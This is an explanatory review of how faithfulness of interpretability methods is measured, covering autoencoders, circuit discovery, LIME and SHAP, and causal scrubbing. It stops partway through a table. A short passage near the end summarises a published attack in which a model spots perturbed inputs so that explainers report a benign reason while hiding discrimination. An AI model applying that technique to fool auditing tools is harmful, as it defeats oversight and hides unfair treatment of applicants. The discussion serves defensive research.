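The two ways of choosing a point on the frontier correspond to two ways of training an autoencoder. An L1 autoencoder minimises reconstruction error plus a weighted penalty on the size of the activations, while a TopK autoencoder fixes the number of active features and minimises the error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares them on a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 values and represents 22 of the features well. With about four active features, TopK found all 22 in every run and L1 found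 77% of them. With 9 to 13 active features, TopK's reconstruction error was about ten times lower. TopK did better at every sparsity tested, so a curve drawn from L1 autoencoders alone would exaggerate how much faithfulness is lost as explanations get simpler.

Autoencoders that are already trained can improve too. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin and Townsend, 2026) replaces the fixed activation function with an adjustable one, which adds 20 numbers to each autoencoder. After at most 25 minutes of further training on one consumer graphics card, reconstruction was better at the same sparsity on all three language models tested.

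Good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, though. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares six types on data whose true features are known. In one setting, all six reconstructed the data about equally well, explaining 40% to 47% of the variance with 60 to 89 active features. On one measure of agreement with the true features, where 1 is perfect, a ReLU autoencoder scored 0.55 and the others scored at most 0.05, with the best reconstructor at 0.01. TopK recovered every well-represented feature in the toy network above but scored 0.05 here, so its success there does not generalize.

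SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for sparse autoencoders in language models, gave similar results. Gains in reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably carry over to practical interpretability tasks, according to *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026). Elimadi also cites a 2026 preprint that found several benchmark measures noisy or poor at telling autoencoders apart, which could explain part of the mismatch.

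### Does a more robust model have a smaller circuit?

Elimadi tested whether a model that looks simpler when analyzed with an autoencoder also has smaller circuits. Elimadi trained one copy of GPT-2 small on a further billion tokens in the ordinary way, and trained other copies on the same text adversarially. In adversarial training, an attack slightly shifts the model's representations of the words in the direction that most harms its predictions, and the model learns to predict well despite the shift.

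The main comparison is between the standard copy and the most robust copy that passed the study's checks. Both completed sentences like "Tom gave a book to" with the right name more than 99% of the time, so neither had a simpler mechanism just because it did the task worse. The attack raised the average loss by 1.64 in the standard copy and by 0.36 in the robust copy.

The autoencoder results were better for the robust model. Its reconstruction error was 2.65% lower with the same number of active features, and the name task involved 1,196 different features instead of 1,612.

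To find circuits, Elimadi ranked the network's 32,491 connections by their estimated importance and kept the top ones. All the others received values from a sentence with the names swapped. The circuit scores on 200 sentences were:

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
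| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on how we read these two columns:

| Reading | Standard model | Robust model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges to reach 70% | 512 | 1,000 | standard |
| Edges to reach 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | tie |
| Edges to reach 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | robust |
| Edges to reach 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | robust |
| Area under the curve | 0.87 | 0.60 | standard |

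Elimadi holds that a set of edges scoring below 85% doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit, so only comparisons at 85% or above concern circuit size. This threshold is reasonable for an explanation that is meant to be nearly complete. But a reader who wants a rough sketch with a few hundred edges would still get a better one from the standard model.

The area under the curve mostly reflects circuits that nobody would use. Elimadi calculates it on a logarithmic scale starting from a single edge, so circuits of up to 512 edges take up 60% of the width, and many of them score below zero. The standard model leads by about 0.38 in the area up to 512 edges, and the robust model leads by about 0.11 in the area beyond that. The standard model's overall lead comes entirely from circuits that recover less than three quarters of the behaviour.

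The size of the robust model's advantage also depends on how the threshold is chosen and applied. Between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, the standard model's score rises only from 0.87 to 0.91, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes the edge count. At a threshold of 88%, the standard model would need 2,000 edges instead of 4,000, and the robust model's advantage would be twofold instead of fourfold. The robust model passes the 95% threshold at 2,000 edges, with a score of 0.97, but falls to 0.92 at 4,000. If it must stay above the threshold, it needs 8,000 edges, and its advantage drops from eightfold to twofold.

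On a true frontier, the score cannot fall as the edge limit rises, because the 2,000-edge circuit is still allowed when the limit is 4,000. The dip shows that ranking edges by estimated importance did not find the best circuit within the higher limit. The curves therefore depend partly on the search method, and Elimadi claims only to compare the smallest circuits that a fixed method finds. A check that assembled the top edges differently raised the area on this task by 0.81, three times the difference between the two models.

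Still, the advantage at high faithfulness seems to extend beyond one pair of models. All four robust models that passed the checks needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%. In a new pair trained on different text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000. However, Elimadi measured each model once, on a single set of sentences, and did not repeat the standard training to see how much its circuits vary. These results support the claim that the robust versions of GPT-2 small have smaller nearly complete circuits for this one task, but not the more general claim that robust models have simpler mechanisms.

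### Is the trade-off forced?

On the frontier, a simpler explanation is by definition less faithful. But we can only locate the frontier when we can check every simpler explanation, as in the three-variable example. For a large network, a measured curve connects the best explanations found so far, and a better method may find explanations that are both simpler and more faithful.

Yan, Huang and colleagues report such an improvement in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). They approximate a network's weight matrix by the product of two mostly zero matrices. This creates sparsely connected intermediate units, which researchers can keep or ablate like any other component. In GPT-2 small, they compared these units with those of a transcoder whose effect on the network's loss matched theirs to within 0.001. On all four tasks, their circuits needed substantially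 fewer edges to preserve the behaviour, and their method used less than 1% as much data as the transcoder.

Adding more zeros to the two matrices shrank the circuits further but made the approximation of the original network slightly worse. Fidelity also depended on what the approximation was fitted to. A version fitted to the weights alone stayed closer to the original matrix, with a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415, while the version fitted to the network's typical activity behaved more like the original network.

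Yan and colleagues score each circuit against the replacement, not the original network, so even a perfect score would leave out the replacement's errors. This matters most when they replace all 48 large weight matrices at once, because the errors accumulate and the loss is 3.90. Further training lowers the loss to 3.44, but it optimizes for predicting text rather than matching the original network. The resulting model may predict text well and have small circuits, yet describe GPT-2 less accurately than its loss suggests.

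Another option is to train a model that is easier to explain from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the most extreme case, only one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

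Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, trade capability for simpler circuits. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more zeros had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted text better. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in training and in use, than dense models of similar ability, and they doubt that the method will ever reach the most capable models.

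They also say that their circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs rather than with averages. In early trials they found this test much harder to pass. The factor of 16 therefore holds for a fairly lenient test and might be different under a stricter one. Their search also selects circuits for task performance, and a circuit can perform well while making different mistakes from the model.

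Some of their evidence for faithfulness does not depend on these scores. In one task, the model decides whether a list in the code is nested inside another. The circuit does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model works the same way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

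Adversarial training can also reduce a model's ability. On a second task, Elimadi's models had to complete a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. The standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, where the score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest. The robust model's circuit was also smaller at 95% faithfulness, with 2,000 edges against 8,000, but Elimadi doesn't count this as support because the model had become worse at the task.

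An explanation of a retrained model does not explain the model it replaced. If a bank has already refused loans using a dense network, a small circuit in a sparse network does not explain those refusals. Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models by training one alongside the other, with translators between their internal values. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

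## Is faithfulness judged on one input, a region or all inputs?

Every point on a fidelity–simplicity frontier depends on a set of test inputs, such as the eight inputs of the running example or the 200 sentences on which Elimadi scored circuits. On a smaller set, a much simpler explanation can be perfectly faithful. Researchers usually describe this difference with the words "local" and "global", but those words cover two separate questions: what the explanation is about (a single output or the whole model) and which inputs researchers test it on.

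| | Tested on one input or its neighbours | Tested on inputs from the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **About one output** | An attribution for one refused loan, tested on slightly altered copies of the application | The rule "C is yes, so the output is yes", given to one applicant and tested on everyone it covers |
| **About the whole model** | A surrogate tree for the loan model, checked on one applicant's file | The same tree's rate of agreement with the model over all applicants |

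A decision tree can explain either one output or the whole model, as Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. A reader can understand all of a small tree. If the tree is too large for that, the reader can still follow the path to one leaf, which explains one prediction. In a balanced tree with 2,048 leaves, each path has only 11 questions.

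To evaluate an attribution method, researchers often explain a few hundred outputs one at a time, test each explanation near its own input and report the mean score. This mean estimates how good the method's next local explanation will be. People may call it global because the inputs come from the whole distribution, but the evaluation includes no explanation of the whole model.

### Why one input is not enough

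Any explanation that returns the model's output on an input x is right at x, whatever it predicts elsewhere. Of the 256 possible yes/no rules with three yes/no inputs, 128 are right on any given input. If A, B and C are all yes and the model outputs yes, those 128 include "y = C", "always yes" and "yes only if all three are yes". To tell these rules apart, we need to compare their outputs with the model's on other inputs around x.

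*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we learn nothing tangible about a complex model from a single local explanation unless we assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. For instance, an applicant who learns that income decided her case could not infer how a slightly higher income would have affected the decision. The paper argues that current local methods are probably unsuitable under the EU's AI Act and calls for more information than one pointwise explanation. A fidelity score for a stated neighbourhood of the input would add such information.

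### How LIME chooses its neighbours

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a widely used method that builds its own comparison points. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?*:

1. List the parts present in the input, such as the words of a text.
2. Make altered copies that keep a random number of these parts, chosen at random.
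3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is high if it is close to the original and low if it is far away.
5. Fit a simple model, typically a linear one with few features, to the weighted results.

The coefficients of the linear model serve as the attribution.

This procedure removes parts but never adds any. If A and B are yes and C is no, C stays at no in all four copies. On those copies the model is equivalent to "A and B", so the explanation cannot show that C alone would also have produced a yes.

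The weights matter too. Suppose A, B and C are all yes, and we compare two candidate explanations, "y = C" and "always yes":

| Comparison points | "y = C" is right | "Always yes" is right |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 100% | 100% |
| The input and the three copies with one feature removed | 75% | 100% |
| All eight copies, weight divided by 4 per removed feature | 87% | 93% |
| All eight copies, weight divided by 2 per removed feature | 85% | 81% |
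| All eight copies, equal weights | 87.5% | 62.5% |

The last three rows use the same eight comparison points, but the better explanation changes with the weights, and so does a linear fit. With equal weights on all eight copies, the coefficients of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. With only the input and its three nearest copies, the coefficients are all 0, because the model outputs yes on all four. LIME could therefore return C as the main reason or return no reason, depending on its settings. The second row is the relevant one for someone who can change only one entry in a credit file.

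A text of 30 words has about a billion possible copies, so LIME has to work from a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that sampling makes the explanations statistically uncertain. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, add that, as far as they know, LIME's implementations don't hold back any copies for testing, so an explanation can fit a few copies too closely. Measuring fidelity on those same copies would overstate it.

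### Attribution methods as fits on different neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues show that eight common attribution methods, LIME included, all approximate the model around x with a linear model. In their notation, a method returns the explanation g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from 𝒵

where ξ is a random change to x, 𝒵 is the distribution of changes and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how far f and g differ after the change. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. Five of them are:

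| Method | Changed inputs | What the linear model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus noise | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | x with features removed, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x with features removed, weighted by a formula from game theory | outputs |

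Two of these methods can disagree about the same output and both be accurate, each on its own neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. For a given class of explanations, let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any member can achieve over the whole domain. However well an explanation in the class fits one neighbourhood, its largest loss on some other neighbourhood is at least d. This follows almost directly from the definition of d, because every explanation in the class has a loss of at least d on some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input can serve as the other neighbourhood.

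For linear explanations of "(A and B) or C", with absolute error as the loss, d is 1/3, which (A + B + 2C)/3 achieves. "Always yes" is exact on the input where all three are yes and on the three inputs that differ from it in one answer, but its error is 1 when all three are no. The theorem doesn't show that the second neighbourhood contains any inputs that matter to the user. It also gives no useful bound when the model is itself linear, since d is then 0.

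In an experiment on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, the test's neighbourhood largely decided which explanation methods did best. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions for 100 test points, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If the method is good, this should leave the prediction nearly unchanged. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when noise was added instead. More recently, Shanklin and colleagues found reversals in two measures' rankings, which shows that the choice of test still matters in 2026.

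Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that exactly recovers the model whenever the model is simple enough to serve as the explanation. On a linear regression, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient returned the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The second result may also be correct. If a model adds 3 points for each year of employment and an applicant has worked for 4 years, 3 is the effect of one more year and 12 is the contribution of all four.

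### Does the same explanation go with the same output?

Dasgupta and colleagues avoid choosing a distance around x. They compare x with other inputs that share its explanation, and define two measures:

- **Consistency** is the probability that another input given the same explanation also gets the same output.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same output, even if the method explains that input differently.

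Each measure has a local value at x, and its global value is the mean of the local values over the input distribution. Consider a method that explains the model "(A and B) or C" as follows, with all eight inputs equally likely:

| Inputs | Explanation given | Output | Local consistency | Local sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is yes (4 inputs) | "C is yes" | yes | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are yes, C is no (1 input) | "A is yes" | yes | 1 | 3/4 |
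| The other 3 inputs | "C is no" | no | 1 | 3/4 |

Global consistency is 1 and global sufficiency is 7/8. The explanation "A is yes" is perfectly consistent only because the method gives it to one input. It applies to four inputs, but the model refuses one of them.

Consistency is a weak requirement on its own. A method that explained every output by repeating it would be perfectly consistent. SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, is also perfectly consistent, because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. Sufficiency is more demanding, but assessing it requires knowing which other inputs an explanation applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore don't assess it for LIME, which doesn't always specify the region where its linear model is accurate.

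Neither consistency nor sufficiency can be estimated if every input gets its own explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two methods can give the same explanations on any finite sample even though one has a true score of 1 on both measures and the other 0.5. In a test on film reviews, a method that highlighted every word had a true score of 1 on both measures but an estimated score of 0, because no two reviews shared an explanation. When explanations do repeat, the number of samples needed grows with the number of distinct explanations. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves used to explain itself, the true value was 1, but an estimate of 0.9 needed 4,300 samples.

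The global values also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split an income dataset into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors, which gives rules like "C is yes", was the most consistent method in one group, at 0.934, while SHAP was the most consistent in the other, at 0.885.

### Local error and global error

An explanation that only has to work near x should be easier to find than one that has to work everywhere. Rao makes this precise by defining the local explanation error at x as the lowest worst-case error that any explanation of complexity k or less can achieve within a neighbourhood of x. His lemma states that the average of this error over all x is no greater than the global error ε(k). The lemma follows because an explanation's largest error inside a neighbourhood can't exceed its largest error anywhere. The best local error is therefore no greater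 than the best global one at every x, which is stronger than the lemma's claim about the average.

The lemma requires ε(k) to be a worst-case error. Take the model "(A and B) or C", limit each rule to one variable, and let each input's neighbourhood be the input itself and the three inputs that differ from it in one value. Five of the eight inputs have an exact local rule, and the other three have a worst-case local error of 1, so the mean local error is 3/8. The global worst-case error is 1, which is consistent with the lemma. But the rule "y = C" has the lowest global expected error, 1/8, which is below the local mean. Comparing a local worst case with a global average can therefore reverse the inequality.

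Rao also claims that the complexity needed for a local explanation grows only logarithmically, on the order of log(Lr/δ). Here L is the most the model's output can change per unit of distance, r is the radius of the ball around x that forms the neighbourhood, and δ is the largest error allowed in the explanation. He says this holds whatever the number of features, though he treats that number as fixed.

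His proof works if r is at most δ/L. The output then changes by no more than δ within the ball, so the explanation can return the single value f(x), which takes few bits to write down. Such an explanation shows only that the output hardly changes nearby, not which feature matters.

For a larger ball, Rao divides the neighbourhood into about (Lr/δ)ᵈ small regions, where d is now the number of features, and uses a program that returns the right constant for each region. With ten features and a radius r of ten times δ/L, there are about ten billion regions. Rao counts the bits needed to specify L, r and δ but not those needed to store the constants. If the program computed the constants from f instead of storing them, it would have to contain f. In his theorem about global explanations, Rao does count one stored value per region, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

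The omitted term cannot be small in general. If it were, the logarithmic bound would also apply to global explanations, because a large enough ball covers the whole domain. But a model can have a small bump or no bump in each of billions of regions and stay within its steepness limit, and a short program cannot record an arbitrary pattern of bumps.

### Why faithful local explanations do not add up to a simple global one

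With rules of up to two variables, every input of "(A and B) or C" has an exact local explanation:

| Input | Rule that is exact for the input and its three neighbours |
|---|---|
| All three are yes | always yes |
| Only A and B are yes | A and B |
| Only A is yes | B or C |
| Only B is yes | A or C |
| Any of the other four | C |

The mean local fidelity is 100%, but no two-variable rule is right on more than seven of the eight inputs. To predict with the five rules, the reader has to know which one applies. That may require checking all three variables, and at that point the original formula is easier to use.

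In general, suppose a selector s picks one of the explanations g₁, …, gₘ for each input, and the chosen explanation is always right there. The selector and the explanations together compute f, so up to small terms

K(f) ≤ K(s) + K(g₁) + … + K(gₘ)

If f is complex and each explanation is simple, there must be many explanations or a complex selector. A random table of yes/no outputs is the extreme case. Two explanations, "always yes" and "always no", are enough, since one of them is right on each input, but the selector then has to reproduce the whole table.

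An average of local faithfulness scores doesn't measure the selector, the rule that determines which explanation applies to each input. Methods that also find the region where each explanation holds provide part of this rule, but the regions add complexity beyond that of the individual explanations.

### One sentence or many

A circuit search can also use a single input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* searched for circuits in GPT-2 small separately for each sentence from a task in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb. For one sentence, a circuit of just 31 edges had an unfaithfulness (the circuit score's distance from 1) of 0.267, but unfaithfulness rose to about 80 as the search added edges. Scores over many sentences improved more steadily as circuits grew.

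The running example shows that a better explanation can do worse on one input. Replacing "always yes" with "y = C" adds a variable and raises the share of correct outputs from 5/8 to 7/8. But when A and B are yes and C is no, "always yes" is right and "y = C" is wrong. Someone who tested only that input would conclude that the extra variable had made the explanation less faithful.

The paper therefore defines "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, which gives each circuit size the worst score found at any larger size. The 31-edge circuit then scores about 80 instead of 0.267, and the curve can no longer rise as edges are added. This removes lucky matches, but it counts the errors of larger circuits against a small one, so the score describes the sequence of circuits the search produced. The score is also still computed on one sentence, and the extreme values there may come largely from a denominator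 near zero.

For scores over many sentences, the paper recommends totalling the circuit's effects and the full model's effects separately, then dividing the circuit's total by the model's. Suppose the full model's preference changes by 5 on one sentence and 0.01 on another, and the circuit's changes by 4.5 and 0.2 respectively. Averaging the two unfaithfulness scores, 0.1 and 19, gives 9.55, while adding first gives 0.06. The second figure is closer to the gap in behaviour, but adding first also lets an overshoot on one sentence cancel a shortfall on another.

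The paper also tried two sentences' circuits on each other. The first sentence calls for a plural verb and the second for a singular one (as in "the teachers the parent likes"). The figures are the probability of verbs in the right form minus that of verbs in the wrong form:

| Sentence begins | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
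| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The senators' circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's preference on its own sentence, but it made the model prefer the wrong verb on the other sentence.

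## What does an average faithfulness score hide?

When researchers score a circuit on many sentences, they average over cases as different as the senators and the teachers, so the score depends on how often each case occurs. For example, the fidelity of "y = C" drops from 87.5% to 59.5% if A and B are each yes 90% of the time and C is still yes half the time, because the one input where the rule fails then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405.

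Such a drop is limited if the new distribution makes no input more than r times as likely as before, because the expected error can then grow at most r-fold. Here the largest increase for any input is 0.9²/0.5² = 3.24 times, so the error can be at most 3.24 × 0.125 = 0.405, which is the rule's actual error. If the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred before, no such limit exists.

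### What a low average error allows

If errors can't be negative, the share of inputs with an error of t or more is at most the mean error divided by t, by Markov's inequality. A mean error of 0.02 can therefore hide errors of 0.5 on up to 4% of inputs. An explanation reaches this limit if it is off by 0.5 on 4% of inputs and exact on the rest.

By the same reasoning, the mean error within a group is at most the overall mean error divided by the group's share of the inputs. If errors range from 0 to 1 and the overall mean is 0.02, a group that makes up 10% of applicants can have a mean error of 0.2, and the explanation can be completely wrong for every applicant in a group that makes up 2%.

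A perfect test result can also hide failures. If an explanation fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 random tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. A group that makes up 1% of inputs contributes only about ten of the 1,000 tests, and even if all ten pass, the failure rate in that group could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. These figures assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests.

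### Errors that cancel

Positive and negative errors can cancel in an average. Suppose a model's scores on two inputs are 2 and 2, and a circuit's are 4 and 0. Both average 2, so the ratio of the means is 100%, although the circuit is wrong on both inputs. Dividing the scores on each input before averaging gives 200% and 0%, which also average 100%. The mean absolute difference is 2, as large as the model's score on each input. Subtracting a fully ablated baseline, as the normalised circuit score does, doesn't prevent the errors from cancelling.

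In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the stricter test under which the circuits of Gao and colleagues were not fully faithful. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The explanation has to assign a meaning to certain parts of the network, and every other part counts as irrelevant. The test then works as follows:

1. Pick a random input from the dataset.
2. Replace each meaningful part's value with its value on another random input for which the meaning is the same.
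3. Replace the values of irrelevant parts with their values on any random input.
4. Do the same to whatever feeds into the meaningful parts, working back to the start of the network.
5. Repeat for many inputs, and compare the average loss with that of the unaltered network.

In one explanation of "(A and B) or C", one unit represents "A and B" and another represents C. On an input where A and B are yes and C is no, causal scrubbing can replace the first unit's value with its value from the input where all three are yes, and the second unit's value with its value from the input where all three are no. If the explanation is right, the output is still yes. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once and tests whether performance stays the same, whereas interchange interventions usually make one swap at a time and often test for a predicted change in the output.

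Redwood Research tried this on a small network that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. On their scale, 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the correct labels are shuffled. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84%, and a more specific one that combined them recovered 72%. A few months later, one of the researchers commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The researcher would have been inclined to accept an explanation scoring around 95%.

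But even a score of 100% would not have shown that the explanation was right, because the test compares averages. Imagine a network that should report whether a sentence's subject is plural, but instead reports whether the last noun before the verb is plural. In the test sentences, half of the subjects are plural, and the last noun agrees with the subject 75% of the time for both kinds of subject, so the network is right 75% of the time. Suppose the proposed explanation is that the network's output depends only on whether the subject is plural. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing each output with the output for another sentence whose subject has the same number, and that output is also right 75% of the time. The explanation therefore recovers all of the performance, even though the network never uses the subject. The swap changes the output on 37.5% of the sentences, but half of these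 changes are from right to wrong and half are from wrong to right, so they cancel out in the average.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports failures of this kind in artificial programs whose workings the researchers knew. The method worked well in the first experiment, where the program added four digits in a certain order and the average loss rose as the proposed order got further from the true one. In later experiments, false explanations recovered the full average loss because the swaps improved some outputs and worsened others. This happened mainly when the program made many mistakes, as the network in the plural example does. If a program is always right, swaps can't improve any of its outputs to offset the damage.

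Redwood Research describes a related case in which a network contains a shortcut and other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. If the dataset includes only inputs where the shortcut works, an explanation that leaves out the suppressing components performs better, which can make up for its other omissions.

A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* proposed comparing the losses input by input, which would catch the error in the plural example. This wouldn't help if the last noun agreed with the subject in every test sentence. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

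### Do failures fall on particular inputs?

An average hides more when failures are concentrated in one group than when they are spread evenly. If an explanation fails on 2% of every kind of input, each applicant faces the same small risk, and the failure rate stays the same when the mix of applicants changes. If all the failures occur in one group, its members face a much higher risk than the average, and the overall failure rate rises if they become a larger share of applicants. Several studies have found failures concentrated in this way.

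Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared fidelity between demographic groups. They trained neural networks and simpler logistic regression models on four datasets and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate. For LIME explanations of the neural networks, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Prediction | Groups | Worst group below the average | Mean gap between groups |
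|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 5 racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| High income | 2 sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case. The gaps were large on two datasets and small on the other two. When the model was a logistic regression, LIME's worst group was never more than 2 points below the average. The global surrogates also had large gaps with the bar exam network, where the worst group was 13.5 points below the average for one type and 11.5 for the other.

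The group with the worst explanations need not be a minority. On the income data, the worse-served sex was 20.6 points behind the other but only 6.9 points behind the average. That sex must therefore have made up about two thirds of the people, which pulled the average down.

When an explanation uses fewer features, some groups can lose more fidelity than others. SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature, because its scores then add up exactly to the model's output, but gaps appeared when it used only some features. LIME's gaps also grew as it used fewer features. Retraining LIME with more weight on the examples it got wrong narrowed the gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets but did not close them.

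Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that unequal errors can mislead an audit for discrimination. If a model approves 50% of each of two groups and a surrogate approves 52% of one and 44% of the other, an auditor who relies on the surrogate will find an 8-point gap that the model doesn't have. They show that the surrogate's gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' mean errors, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative. Errors within a group can also cancel out, so a surrogate that wrongly approves 10% of a group and wrongly refuses another 10% will match the model's approval rate for that group despite being wrong about a fifth of its members.

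### Failures on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked at inputs unlike the training data. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types to predict which type closes next. They then simplified one attention mechanism by keeping only the few strongest dimensions of the values that determine where it attends.

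With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar patterns of nesting. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar patterns.

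Another simplification, which put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position, made people too optimistic about the original model. It matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

The problem also occurred in larger models trained on Java code. With one attention mechanism simplified, a model matched the original's predictions less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps came from simplifying a mechanism that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. When the next characters belonged to a repeated word, the simplified and original models agreed 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap, so not every unfamiliar input is a problem.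 These were still small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

### Circuits tested on other versions of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, then tested that circuit on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. A circuit failed if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

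| Result | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

One of the tasks gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. On a test set with nine questions about the first item for every one about the eighth, the circuit would average 0.86, above the 0.8 that researchers often require.

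This task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect one kind of problem. All nine pairs from a task that involves continuing repeated sequences worked in both directions. The count also treats a small but statistically clear shortfall the same as a drop from 0.93 to 0.27.

A high score on a mixed test set is not evidence of a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the edges of the mixed circuit belonged to one or both of the separate circuits. The search had combined two mechanisms, which can't be seen from the average score.

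Training models to be sparse doesn't seem to solve this. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the sparse models of Gao and colleagues also used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models got sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap may therefore only mean that the models reuse the same components for unrelated purposes.

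### Models built to mislead

Someone can also cause these failures deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on methods that explain a model by altering its inputs. Altered copies often look unlike real data, so a model can include a detector that recognises them. For example, a lender could build a model that refuses real applicants because of their race but judges altered copies by income. LIME fits its explanation to the copies, so its explanation would be income. That explanation could match the model on nearly every copy and still give the wrong reason for every real decision.

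An average over altered copies would not expose this model, however many copies the evaluator used, but comparing the explanation with the model's decisions on real applicants could. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

### Between the average and the maximum

Other statistics show more of the distribution of errors. The 95th percentile is the error that 95% of inputs do not exceed. The mean of the worst 5% averages the errors beyond that point. The table compares four explanations with the same mean error:

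| Pattern of errors | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean of worst 5% | Largest |
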